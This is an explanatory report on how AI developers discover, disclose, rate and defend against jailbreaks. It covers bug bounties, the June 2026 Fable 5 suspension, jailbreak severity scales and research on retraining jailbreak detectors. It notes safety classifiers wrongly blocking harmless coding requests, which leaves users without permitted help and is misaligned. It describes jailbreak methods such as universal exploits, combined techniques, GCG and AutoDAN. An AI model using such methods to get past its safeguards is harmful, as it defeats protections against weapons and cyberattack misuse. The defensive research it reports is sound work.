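A person who wants to use a jailbreak for months could discover one alone, but they would have to find it well before bug bounty participants and "actors who post jailbreaks publicly" did, because Anthropic would start working on a fix as soon as it heard. They could also buy one, but the seller would have to deal only with customers who kept quiet, since any of them could report the jailbreak to Anthropic and claim the bounty. Anthropic thinks both routes are unlikely.

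The argument about the second route depends on different people tending to find the same jailbreaks. This is plausible for simple exploits, since thousands of people try similar things. Anthropic's tests make it less certain for the jailbreaks the company worries about most. In a public challenge on an earlier version of its classifiers, 339 people got an answer to the first of eight forbidden questions, but only four got answers to all eight, after an average of about 50 hours' work. If so few people succeed, an attacker who does might well have found a jailbreak that nobody else will find for some time. But the same results are also evidence that few attackers would get that far.

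Anthropic said it would watch for signs that the argument was failing. One would be a universal jailbreak selling on the black market for more than the bounty pays, because people who find jailbreaks would have a reason to sell them elsewhere. Another would be fewer people taking part in the bounty. If Anthropic learns of a change that could materially weaken its case, the executive responsible for its safety policy must investigate and take corrective action within 30 days.

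### Private reports and bug bounties

Anyone can report a dangerous answer to Anthropic from inside its products or by email. For more serious findings, the company runs a bug bounty through the security company HackerOne, paying outsiders who report flaws privately. Participants apply for approval, sign a non-disclosure agreement and receive free access to a version of the model. They then try to get past its classifiers on eight questions about biological weapons. Software checks whether the answers contain enough information to count.

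The payment depends on how universal the jailbreak is and how good the resulting answers are. In 2025, Anthropic calculated that the top payment of $26,000 came to $520 an hour for a skilled tester who needed 50 hours. At the 2026 maximum of $45,000, the same work would earn $900 an hour. Anthropic pays smaller sums for jailbreaks that are not universal, because it wants people to keep taking part even if they never find a universal one. On average, more than 100 people were active each month between May 2025 and February 2026.

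A bounty has an advantage for the developer over a forum, where people mostly post finished exploits. Anthropic can watch participants work and train on their attempts, including the failures that nobody would bother to post. It also knows which model and safeguards each attempt targeted, which a Reddit post often leaves out.

The main disadvantage of a bounty is that it only attracts reports of what it pays for. Somebody with an excellent exploit for fraud or hate speech gets nothing from a programme about biological weapons. It is also unclear whether Anthropic still rewards people for passing on jailbreaks they have seen in public. In 2025, it wrote that the bounty encouraged reports of both new and publicly available jailbreaks, but by February 2026 it described the top payment as a reward for "novel" universal ones. A report of an obscure post might qualify if "novel" means new to Anthropic,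 but if it means new to everyone, a person who spots a dangerous exploit on a forum has no financial reason to mention it.

Anthropic added to these channels in June 2026, after Amazon researchers reported a narrow jailbreak and the US government restricted Fable 5 in response. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced a second HackerOne programme, for jailbreaks that unblock help with cyberattacks, and a team that would provide "24/7 monitoring of key jailbreak submission channels". People use submission channels to send reports to the company, and the team's job is to make sure that somebody reads those reports promptly. An exploit that its author posts on Discord and never submits would not reach this team unless someone else reported it.

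### Hiring jailbreakers and inviting testers

Developers can also hire jailbreakers. In early 2023 Alex Albert created JailbreakChat, a collection of prompts he had seen on Reddit and other forums, along with some of his own. He compared a successful jailbreak to unlocking the next level of a video game (Fortune, 2023). He later joined Anthropic. Somebody with his background knows which prompt authors are worth reading and can recognise a new version of an old exploit, which is hard to learn from a vendor's report. His hiring doesn't show how much of this he has done at Anthropic, or that there is a policy of recruiting from the forums.

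More often, developers give outside experts access to a model before its release. The UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 this way in 2026 and found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks, many of which took its testers only hours to develop. OpenAI disclosed the finding when it released the model in July. Developers can learn about serious weaknesses from such testing before the public can look for them, but they can't learn which exploits will become popular after release.

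### What the EU asks of developers

The European Union's AI Act places extra obligations on the companies behind the most advanced models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a way to meet the safety and security obligations. The Code is voluntary, as its chairs explain on artificialintelligenceact.eu, but a company that does not sign it must still comply with the Act by some other means.

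Developers who sign the Code of Practice have to keep watching a model after they release it. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* lists adversarial testing and post-market surveillance (tracking how a product behaves once people are using it) among the methods for analysing risks. It also lists continuous monitoring among the safety measures that signatories maintain throughout a model's life. Public jailbreaks are an obvious thing to monitor because they show how safeguards fail in use. But two companies that both monitor continuously could put very different amounts of effort into reading forums.

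The Code also covers private reporting, according to HackerOne's *The EU’s GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI*. While the experts were drafting the Code, HackerOne recommended adversarial testing, procedures for disclosing flaws, and bug bounties, and it writes that the final text reflects many of its recommendations. HackerOne sells bug bounty services, so it has an interest in both the recommendations and the claim that the drafters adopted many of them.

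In June 2026, Anthropic voluntarily committed to notifying the US government when it identifies significant jailbreaks or patterns of misuse. The commitment does not specify how much effort Anthropic should put into finding jailbreaks.

### Publish at once or report privately?

Pliny and some other jailbreakers publish working exploits as soon as they find them, while developers prefer to receive them privately. Both sides have reasonable arguments.

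A private report gives the developer time to prepare a fix before anyone can misuse the exploit. Publishing the exploit makes it more dangerous, and Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks reflects this. A technique that is already public gets the full score for how easily an attacker could obtain it, while one that a trusted reporter has kept confidential can score zero.

One argument for publishing a jailbreak is that it gets the developer to act. Kumar's experience suggests this, as does Anthropic's list of what determines how and when it responds to a jailbreak, which begins with whether the jailbreak is widely known. Developers have good reason to deal with public exploits first, since more people can use them, but a person who reports privately may therefore wait longer for a fix than one who posts on X. Publication also lets outsiders check whether the prompt has stopped working,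 which they can't do when only the developer and the reporter know it.

Publishers can also point to software security, where people have argued about the same question for decades. A common compromise is to report a flaw privately and publish it after a set period, whether or not the company has fixed it. Anthropic endorses responsible public disclosure of software flaws, arguing that defenders gain more from the information than attackers do.

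The comparison with software flaws is limited because fewer defenders can act on a published jailbreak. Thousands of companies that run a web server can install an update or switch the server off after someone publishes a flaw in it, but only Anthropic can change Claude's safeguards after someone publishes a jailbreak for Claude. Most other readers can do little with the jailbreak except use it or study it. A deadline also works best when the company can fix the flaw completely, and Anthropic notes that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks.

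Shen and colleagues found that posted jailbreaks often work on models from several companies, so a public post about a Claude jailbreak may also help Google and OpenAI defend their models. A private report to Anthropic does not reach them unless Anthropic or the reporter passes it on.

Whether to publish a jailbreak or report it privately therefore depends largely on what it makes the model produce. Publishing one that produces rude jokes does little harm and may be the quickest way to tell every developer at once. The case for reporting privately is much stronger if the jailbreak gets detailed help with a biological weapon, since even a few days of public availability could do harm. The person who wrote the jailbreak has to judge how dangerous it is, often without the expertise to assess the model's answers.

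Even Pliny does not publish everything. On 24 July 2026, he said that he had a universal jailbreak and was withholding it. Outsiders cannot test this claim while the prompt remains private. His record makes it believable that he had found something, but in June he and Anthropic disagreed about how much his Fable 5 jailbreak achieved, even though he had posted that exploit. Outsiders have even less evidence for judging one he withholds. Such an announcement tells a developer that a weakness may exist but not where it is, so it gives them little more than a reason to contact the author and test the model harder.

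### Bans and legal protection

To find out whether an exploit is universal, a person has to try it on seriously harmful requests. Anthropic's usage policy forbids requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks, and the company enforces it. In the logs, a hobbyist testing an exploit may look exactly like an attacker using one. Participants in the bounty avoid this problem because Anthropic has approved them and given them special access, but that access covers only the eight questions. Someone who tests other subjects, or who hasn't applied, has no such protection and may lose their account.

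In security research, a "safe harbour" is a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith. Without one, a person who breaks the rules to find a jailbreak risks being sued or banned if they report it under their own name. They may feel safer posting it under a pseudonym, even if they would rather have told the developer, but doing so on X is riskier now that its terms forbid jailbreaking.

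Under a safe harbour, attackers could claim to be testing, and the developer would have to distinguish them from real testers. Anthropic largely avoids this problem by vetting people first and limiting what they may ask, but this excludes most of the people who post jailbreaks for fun and don't want to fill in an application.

### When jailbreaks leave public view

After Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, developers had to follow its former users to Discord, where an employee has to join each server and keep up with the conversation. Smaller developers are less likely to have staff available for this.

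The move to closed servers also causes a problem for Anthropic's definition of a publicly known jailbreak. An exploit that thousands of people share on Discord might never turn up in an internet search, so it would not count as public under that definition, even though an attacker could get it by joining the server. A developer that relied on searches could see fewer public jailbreaks after a forum closes, even if just as many people were using them. Vendors who watch closed servers can correct for this if they get into the right ones.

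Bug bounties also take information out of public view. The developer that runs one learns more than it would from a post, but participants in Anthropic's programme sign a non-disclosure agreement, so other companies and academic researchers may never see what they found. Collections like JailbreakHub exist only because people posted their exploits publicly. If the most skilled jailbreakers move to bounties, later collections will contain a larger share of amateur work, and a detector that performs well on those collections may do worse against the exploits that experts sell to developers.

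## How does a developer judge whether a posted jailbreak matters?

A developer that learns of a jailbreak has to decide whether to fix it, and fixes have drawbacks. When Anthropic trained a classifier to block one particular technique in June 2026, it also flagged more harmless coding requests. Before accepting a drawback like that, a developer needs to know whether the jailbreak works, whether the answers are harmful and correct, how many kinds of request it unblocks, and whether it gives an attacker anything they couldn't get from other tools.

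Suppose someone posts a screenshot in which the food company's chatbot gives away the recipe for its tomato soup. The company's staff would try the prompt themselves. If they got a recipe, they would compare it with the real one, because a chatbot that doesn't know the recipe may make up a plausible one. They would try the same exploit on the bread recipe. They would also check whether the soup recipe is already printed on the tin, in which case the safeguard failed but the chatbot revealed nothing that wasn't already public.

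### Does it work?

Kumari notes that a prompt may fail once and succeed when repeated or changed. A genuine screenshot therefore shows only that a jailbreak worked once, and a few failed attempts to reproduce it are weak evidence that it doesn't work. If an exploit works one time in 20, somebody who tries it five times has a 77% chance of seeing only refusals. Staff need to run it many times and record the success rate. Even a low rate may be a problem because an attacker can keep trying, though repeated attempts give the developer more chances to notice the account.

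Staff also have to check which model produced the response. Anthropic says that when the classifier it added in June blocks a request to Fable 5, the request goes to Claude Opus 4.8 instead and the user sees a notice. Someone who misses the notice, or crops it out of a screenshot, could present an ordinary Opus 4.8 response as a jailbreak of Fable 5.

The next check is to send the same request without the jailbreak. Anthropic lists hacking-related uses that Fable 5's classifiers are meant to allow, such as debugging, taking malware apart to study it, and asking about historical vulnerabilities (flaws in software that an attacker could use). If a post claims to unlock one of these, the model would probably have answered without the jailbreak. Anthropic also doesn't try to stop people from getting Claude to reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions that the company gives the model,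 because it publishes those instructions itself.

### Is the answer harmful and correct?

People often overstate how well a jailbreak works because the easiest thing to check is whether the model refused. Yu and colleagues checked only this. Shen and colleagues were stricter, but they didn't test whether the answers would work either. A response that isn't a refusal can still be vague or wrong. The person who posts it may not notice, since a hobbyist usually can't tell whether a page of chemistry is correct.

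Many posted exploits give the model extra work, such as staying in character, swearing in every sentence or writing two answers at once, which may well make it worse at explaining something difficult. A developer can measure the loss by asking the model harmless questions with known answers, with and without the exploit, and comparing the scores. If the model normally gets 90% of a set of chemistry questions right but gets 60% with the exploit, its answers to forbidden chemistry questions are probably less reliable too.

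Errors in a jailbroken model's answers limit attackers most when they lack the expertise to spot them. Suppose the model lists 50 possible flaws in a program and only two are real. A novice wouldn't know which two to use. An expert could check all 50, but would then be supplying the skill the model was supposed to provide. Anthropic gives such a jailbreak a lower severity score for this reason.

Staff can check code by running it on a test machine, but for biological weapon instructions they depend on experts to read the answer and judge whether it would work. Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave, writing in AI Frontiers, propose that an independent organisation take in jailbreak reports and have outside specialists assess such answers. At present, a person who reports a jailbreak may never learn whether anyone assessed the answer. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI screenshots that included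 redacted guidance on building a chemical weapon and received only an automated reply.

### How much does it unblock?

A jailbreak can get past a classifier without producing anything harmful, because developers set some classifiers to block harmless requests on purpose. Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four categories:

| Category | Example | What the classifiers should do |
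|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a system to test its security | Block, until Anthropic can restrict access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Fixing a known flaw in code | Allow |

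A "dual use" ability is one that both attackers and defenders want. Anthropic calls the requests it blocks as a precaution a "safety margin". It accepts the extra false positives so that it misses fewer dangerous requests.

Anthropic calls a jailbreak "minor" if it reaches only into the safety margin. Narrow harmful jailbreaks and universal ones get past the margin to dangerous behaviour. A classifier's failure to stop a request it was set to stop can therefore be trivial or serious, and the developer has to look at what the model produced to find out which.

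A developer needs a threshold for calling a jailbreak "universal". FAR.AI, a non-profit that Gleave leads and that tests models' safeguards, sets it at success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain, such as biology or cybersecurity. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that the group combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks and ran them against each of four models. It found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

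If every attack in a test fails, the model may still be vulnerable to attacks that weren't tried. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 before its release, although OpenAI may have fixed those by the time FAR.AI ran its tests. FAR.AI's results also suggest that a developer can underrate a posted technique by testing it alone. Attacks that experts built by combining posted techniques accounted for 385 of the 448 successes on Grok, though they made up only a third of the attacks.

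### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government reached different conclusions about a single jailbreak, and Anthropic had to take its newest models offline.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June. They share one model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for defending software. Everyone else got Fable 5, whose safeguards were supposed to prevent access to the most dangerous abilities. In the launch announcement, Anthropic admitted that these safeguards were stricter than ideal and would sometimes block harmless requests.

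On 10 June, Pliny publicly claimed to have got past the safeguards, and Anthropic disputed the claim. The company's reply concerned only its strongest safeguards and dangerous content, so Pliny may still have made the model say something it should have refused. The two sides may have disagreed more about whether the result mattered than about what happened.

On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control order. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

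According to Anthropic, the order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, not Pliny's post or anything else on a forum. The researchers had gotten Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities, essentially by asking it to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in the report. On 26 June, the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

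Anthropic reported that the new classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. This figure covers only the technique in the report, and people who write jailbreaks are used to rewording them when they stop working. Anthropic also said that the classifier flagged harmless requests more often in routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often. Users had complained that Fable 5 was too restrictive even before this change, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

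### Was the jailbreak serious enough?

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. The company gave the same tasks to other models and found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. At least eight models, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit.

Anthropic also argued more generally that if one narrow jailbreak were reason enough to withdraw a model, nobody could release a new one, because it suspects that no developer can currently build a model that resists every jailbreak. For Fable 5, it aimed to keep jailbreaks either narrow or very difficult to find, and to catch misuse by monitoring. Anthropic says that it, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private organisations tested the safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch without finding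 a universal jailbreak.

The government's reasons are harder to assess because most of what is known about them comes from Anthropic. The company wrote on 12 June that the order cited national security authorities but gave no details of the concern, and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. Still, the government had a reasonable case for caution. Fable 5 had been available for three days, and only its safeguards separated it from Mythos 5. If people could bypass those safeguards by asking the model to fix code, officials had reason to wonder what else such a simple request might produce. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* cites a remark that Mythos had broken into classified systems for the National Security Agency within hours.

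The comparison with weaker models answers only part of this worry. It shows that those models could find the flaws in Amazon's report, but not what would happen if someone used the same technique to look for a flaw that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic concluded that the technique had not exposed any abilities unique to Mythos. It may have tested this directly, but its published results concern the flaws in the report.

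Anthropic's descriptions of the report also changed. On 12 June, it mentioned a small number of minor, already known vulnerabilities. It included the demonstration of an exploit only in its 30 June account, which still described the whole case as routine defensive work. Yet in July Anthropic listed exploit development among the high-risk uses it wants Fable 5 to block. A reader could reasonably conclude that the jailbreak had produced at least one thing the safeguards were there to stop. However, a short demonstration is not necessarily usable in an attack, and defenders write them to show that a flaw is real.

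Outside opinion mostly favours Anthropic but rests on little evidence. Techzine agreed that the jailbreak was "minor" at most and that the US response was too strong, but acknowledged that it knew very little about the specifics. Anthropic reported that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested both the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. FAR.AI provided more independent evidence when it failed to find a universal jailbreak in Fable 5. However, it published that result four weeks after the new classifier came into use, and the result does not show whether one narrow jailbreak was dangerous.

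Developers' judgments about jailbreaks of their own models call for caution. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write in AI Frontiers that developers have an incentive to understate the severity of jailbreaks because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, and that many grade jailbreaks by rules outsiders can't see. In FAR.AI's experience, they write, companies listen to reports but contest how serious they are. Anthropic's incentive was especially strong in June because its newest models were offline. Its conclusion is plausible, and the government eventually lifted the controls. But this happened only after Anthropic had added the new classifier, so it's hard to tell whether officials had accepted Anthropic's view of the jailbreak or were satisfied that it no longer worked.

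### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Part of the difficulty was that Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity. Software security has used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) for about two decades to rate flaws so that companies know which to fix first. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that jailbreaks need an equivalent because developers will never eliminate them and so must prioritize.

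In early July, Anthropic published a draft of such a scale, which it had worked on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale covers cybersecurity only and has four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools can do the same | Answers at the level of an expert, with severe consequences if someone misuses them |
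| Breadth | How many different tasks or targets it works on | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn it into an attack | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain it | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter has kept it secret | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

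Capability gain depends on whether a jailbreak's answers would help someone who already knows a lot about hacking, while ease of weaponization depends on how much someone needs to know about using AI models to get those answers. A jailbreak that produces excellent hacking advice but takes a week of delicate prompting each time would rate high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

The assessor adds up the four scores, and the total places the jailbreak at one of five levels: informational (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the assessor skips the addition and rates the jailbreak CJS-0.

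Mitchell (2026) gives two examples in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4. A prompt that produces a simple SQL injection, an attack on a website's database that many tutorials explain, is rated CJS-0.

Assessors may raise the final level above the calculated one but may not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has already revealed a serious unknown flaw in widely used software, even though the technique is narrow or unreliable. They might also raise it if a fix will take a long time, or if the jailbreak is more dangerous in combination with another one. The rule limits a developer's ability to understate an embarrassing result once the four scores are chosen, but a developer that wanted a low level could still get one by giving a low score for capability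 gain.

### The same jailbreak before and after someone posts it

Imagine a technique, A, that gets a model to find a type of flaw that existing tools tend to miss. A tester discovers it and tells only the developer. A month later, someone else posts it on X. A second technique, B, is also on X, but it produces only what a tutorial would. With invented scores, the assessments would look like this:

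| | A, reported privately | A, after the post | B, posted publicly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Breadth | 1 | 1 | Not scored |
| Ease of weaponization | 1 | 1 | Not scored |
| Discoverability | 0 | Full marks | Not scored |
| Result | Total of 4 | 4 plus full marks for discoverability | CJS-0 |

Posting jailbreak A changes only its discoverability. The model still gives the same answers, so capability gain and breadth stay the same. Ease of weaponization also stays the same, because Anthropic measures it from the point where the attacker already has the technique. The total rises, and the level rises too if the new total falls in a higher band. Other users would probably shorten and adapt the text, as they did with DAN, and an easier-to-use or broader version would need a new assessment.

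B stays at CJS-0 even if a million people see it. A developer following the scale would therefore not treat popularity as a measure of danger, and could leave many forum posts alone. The prompts that made ChatGPT swear provided no capability gain in this sense, even if they annoyed OpenAI.

A jailbreak's score can also fall over time without anyone fixing it. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it then, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. A model that finds it today gives attackers no new capability, because every scanner already detects it.

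By this reasoning, the Amazon jailbreak would apparently be CJS-0 if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything it enabled. This rating would not independently support Anthropic's position, because the company drafted the scale within weeks of the suspension, and its main argument against the order became the scale's most important axis.

When a developer compares a jailbreak with what other tools can do, those tools include other companies' models, some of which are easy to jailbreak. FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while more than $14,200 of searching found none for Fable 5. If an attacker can get the same help from Grok, a jailbreak of Fable 5 adds little, and a low score correctly describes the attacker's gain. But every developer could use this argument about every other, so one company's weak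 safeguards would make jailbreaks of everyone else's models look less urgent.

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* uses a different scheme, which rates a jailbreak as more severe the more models and companies it affects. This is useful for publicly posted jailbreaks, which often work on several companies' models. In some cases, though, the result is nearly the opposite of the one on Anthropic's scale. A prompt that works on ten models scores highly with 0DIN for that reason, but on Anthropic's scale its capability gain could be zero because nine other models give the same help.

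### The Frontier Model Forum's version

By 9 November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, had released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. Like Anthropic's draft, it covers jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* calls the two frameworks strikingly similar and suggests, without confirmation, that Anthropic may have helped write the Forum's version.

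The four axes remain under slightly different names: capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. The Forum scores each from 0 to 3. Gain and scope determine how severe a jailbreak is, while the two kinds of ease determine how likely someone is to use it. The Forum combines severity and likelihood into a rating from low to critical. If someone posts a jailbreak that only a well-funded attacker could otherwise have found, its ease of discovery rises from 0 to 3, which makes it more likely to be used, but its severity stays the same.

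The Forum also gave capability gain more influence over the rating. In Anthropic's draft, a gain of zero ends the assessment, but any higher gain is just one of four numbers added together. A jailbreak that gives attackers a very small advantage could therefore be rated several levels higher because it is broad, easy to use and public. In the Forum's version, according to Tom's Hardware, capability gain sets both a minimum and a maximum for the rest of the score. This should prevent a high rating for a well-known jailbreak that gives attackers little help.

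A capability gain of 3 now means that the jailbroken model performs about as well in cyberattacks as it would without safeguards. Anthropic's top score instead required expert-level answers. The new definition accounts for jailbreaks that make a model's answers worse, since the model then performs below its level without safeguards. The definition is less clear for weak models. A jailbreak might restore all of a weak model's ability and still give an attacker nothing that better tools don't offer, which would seem to qualify for both a 3 and a 0. The emphasis on existing tools suggests that 0 is the intended score.

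Secrecy also seems to count for less in the Forum's version than in Anthropic's draft. According to Tom's Hardware, a jailbreak scores zero for ease of discovery in the Forum's version if finding it is very expensive or requires special access or equipment. A simple prompt that one tester has reported privately might then score above zero, since somebody else could easily find it. This seems more realistic, because secrecy offers little protection if thousands of hobbyists are trying similar things.

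A zero means that the developer should handle the jailbreak in the ordinary way, under its usage policies and the existing ratings for software flaws. The Forum stresses that such a jailbreak can still be harmful. The zero is also temporary, because the Forum, like Anthropic, compares jailbreaks with the tools available at the time, so a rating from 2026 may mean something different in 2028.

The Forum is taking comments on version 1.0 until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework before then. A shared scale also doesn't settle who should do the scoring. If developers grade jailbreaks of their own models, they set the capability gain score, which determines most of the result. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposed in AI Frontiers that people who report jailbreaks be able to appeal to an independent expert. A company's leadership could overrule the expert, but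 it would have to publish how often it did.

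## How are posted jailbreaks used to train and test safeguards, and does it work?

A developer can train a safeguard on a posted jailbreak to block that prompt and others like it. The developer can also test every new model with the prompt. Both methods work well against posted jailbreaks and fairly well against close variants. They work much less well against someone who studies the safeguard and designs an attack to beat it.

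### Why developers update the classifier first

Retraining a frontier model takes a lot of time and money. According to Piet and colleagues, the safety training in the models people use is therefore often months behind the latest jailbreaks. Safety classifiers are much smaller, and theirs, with 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), is small enough to retrain every week. In June 2026, Anthropic also trained a new classifier for Fable 5 to block a single technique.

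Retraining a model can also make it worse at something it did well. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol answered the most severe biology requests safely 94.3% of the time, compared with 95.8% for GPT-5.5, though it also wrongly refused far fewer harmless biology requests. A developer that changes only the classifier avoids such side effects in the model itself.

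A posted exploit needs preparation before it is useful for training. If the food company trains a classifier on 500 copies of an exploit, all ending with the question about tomato soup, the classifier might learn to flag soup instead of the exploit. It would then miss the exploit when it is used to request the bread recipe, and block customers who ask what to serve with soup. The company would do better to combine the exploit with many different questions and include many harmless requests. Piet and colleagues gave each exploit in their dataset a different harmful question, from a pool of more than 3,900, so that a detector could not succeed by memorising common questions.

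### How quickly a detector goes out of date

The best way to measure how long a detector stays accurate would be to run it on real ChatGPT traffic, but outside researchers can't get that traffic for privacy reasons. Piet and colleagues built a substitute, the JailbreaksOverTime dataset, with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023. The harmless requests are real ones from WildChat. About 900 of the jailbreaks are the JailbreakHub prompts that the researchers had relabelled.

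The other 3,000 jailbreaks simulate what people might have sent each day. The researchers found 76 usable exploits in 188 archived copies of the JailbreakChat website, which showed how many votes each exploit had at the time. They drew ten jailbreaks for each day. About half the draws imitated novices, who were more likely to pick an exploit the more votes it had. The rest imitated experienced users, who preferred the exploits that were gaining votes fastest.

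Piet and colleagues trained a detector on the first month of data and ran it on the next nine months. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% by the end. They explain that developers train their models to resist known jailbreaks, so the ones that still work look less and less like the ones the detector learned from.

A detector that misses 5.5% of jailbreaks, averaged over many simulated users, may still miss a few particular exploits almost every time. Someone who reads a forum can find out which exploits those are and use them to get past the detector consistently.

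### Retraining on the detector's own labels

Labelling all of each week's requests by hand to retrain the detector would be far too expensive, so Piet and colleagues tried having the detector label them. Each week, it sorted the new requests into jailbreaks and harmless ones, and the researchers trained the next version as if all those labels were correct. Over the nine months, this cut the share of missed jailbreaks from about 4% to 0.3%, at the same false positive rate of 0.1%, and retraining with correct labels did no better.

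A detector can improve by training on its own labels when jailbreaks change gradually. Suppose it gives one version of DAN a 99% probability of being a jailbreak, and the next, slightly reworded version 90%. It labels both correctly. After retraining on those labels, it gives the newer version a higher probability and is more likely to recognise the one after that. But if the detector misses a jailbreak, it labels the prompt harmless, and the retrained detector learns the same mistake.

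The detector also has to be good to begin with, as these results at a false positive rate of 1% show:

| Correct labels at the start | Retraining | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|
| One month | None | 2.0% |
| One month | Weekly, with the detector's own labels | 0.2% |
| One month | Weekly, with correct labels | 0.2% |
| One week | None | 2.0% |
| One week | Weekly, with the detector's own labels | 2.5% |
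| One week | Monthly, with the detector's own labels | 3.3% |
| One week | Weekly, with correct labels | 0.2% |

With only a week of correct labels, retraining made the detector worse. To save money, the researchers also tried retraining only on the half of the data that the detector classified with the least confidence. It then missed 2.2% of jailbreaks, slightly more than it missed without retraining.

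A developer would probably get worse results than these in practice. The 76 exploits from JailbreakChat supplied 3,000 of the jailbreaks, so each one appeared about 40 times on average with different questions attached. Once the detector has learned to recognise an exploit, it can easily catch the remaining copies.

Jailbreaks are also far rarer in real traffic than in the dataset, which has one for every five harmless requests. Suppose one request in 10,000 is a jailbreak. Among a million requests, a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% would flag about 100 jailbreaks and 1,000 harmless requests. If it then retrained on those labels, about ten in eleven of its jailbreak examples would be harmless requests. The developer would need people to check at least the flagged requests.

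Piet and colleagues also considered only universal jailbreaks that people wrote by hand and sent as a single message, which excludes methods like Crescendo that spread an attack over a conversation. They assumed that attackers either don't know about the detector or don't try to get around it. This may be reasonable for a novice who copies a prompt from a website, but not for the people who write the prompts, since they change them because the old ones have stopped working.

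### Testing whether an exploit works on other questions

Self-training fails if a jailbreak is so unlike the earlier ones that the detector labels it harmless. Piet and colleagues therefore built a second system, called active monitoring, which checks what a prompt does rather than what it looks like.

If the food company's chatbot gives away the soup recipe, the system detects the forbidden answer and separates the customer's message into the exploit and the question about soup. It then attaches the exploit to ten other forbidden questions. If the chatbot answers those too, the customer has used a universal jailbreak.

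In the real system, OpenAI's moderation software flags the harmful answers, and a language model separates the exploit from the payload, correctly about 95% of the time. The system then tries the exploit on ten questions about different kinds of harm, such as violence and self-harm, and classifies the prompt as a jailbreak if at least five kinds appear in the answers.

Counting different kinds of harm keeps the system from mistaking a narrow jailbreak for a universal one. Some long prompts produce the same answer whatever question follows them. A jailbreak for writing violent stories, for example, might produce ten violent stories in response to ten unrelated questions. A system that counted harmful answers would give it ten out of ten, but this one records only one kind of harm and correctly classifies the jailbreak as not universal.

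Active monitoring was less accurate than the retrained detector on ordinary jailbreaks. At a false positive rate of 1%, it missed 4.1% of those that had produced a harmful answer, while the detector missed 0.2% of all jailbreaks. Its advantage was with unfamiliar attacks. The researchers tried both systems on prompts from GCG and AutoDAN, two programs that search automatically for text that defeats a model. Neither program had contributed to the dataset. These are the shares that each system caught of the attacks that worked:

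| Source of the attacks | Active monitoring | Retrained detector |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 79% | 14% |
| AutoDAN | 51% | 10% |

Active monitoring also caught some ordinary jailbreaks that the detector had missed. Of the missed prompts, 57% had produced a harmful answer, and active monitoring identified 75% of those. But these percentages are based on fewer than ten prompts, because the detector's miss rate was 0.2% on a dataset this size. The results for GCG and AutoDAN, which come from 2,800 prompts, are much better evidence.

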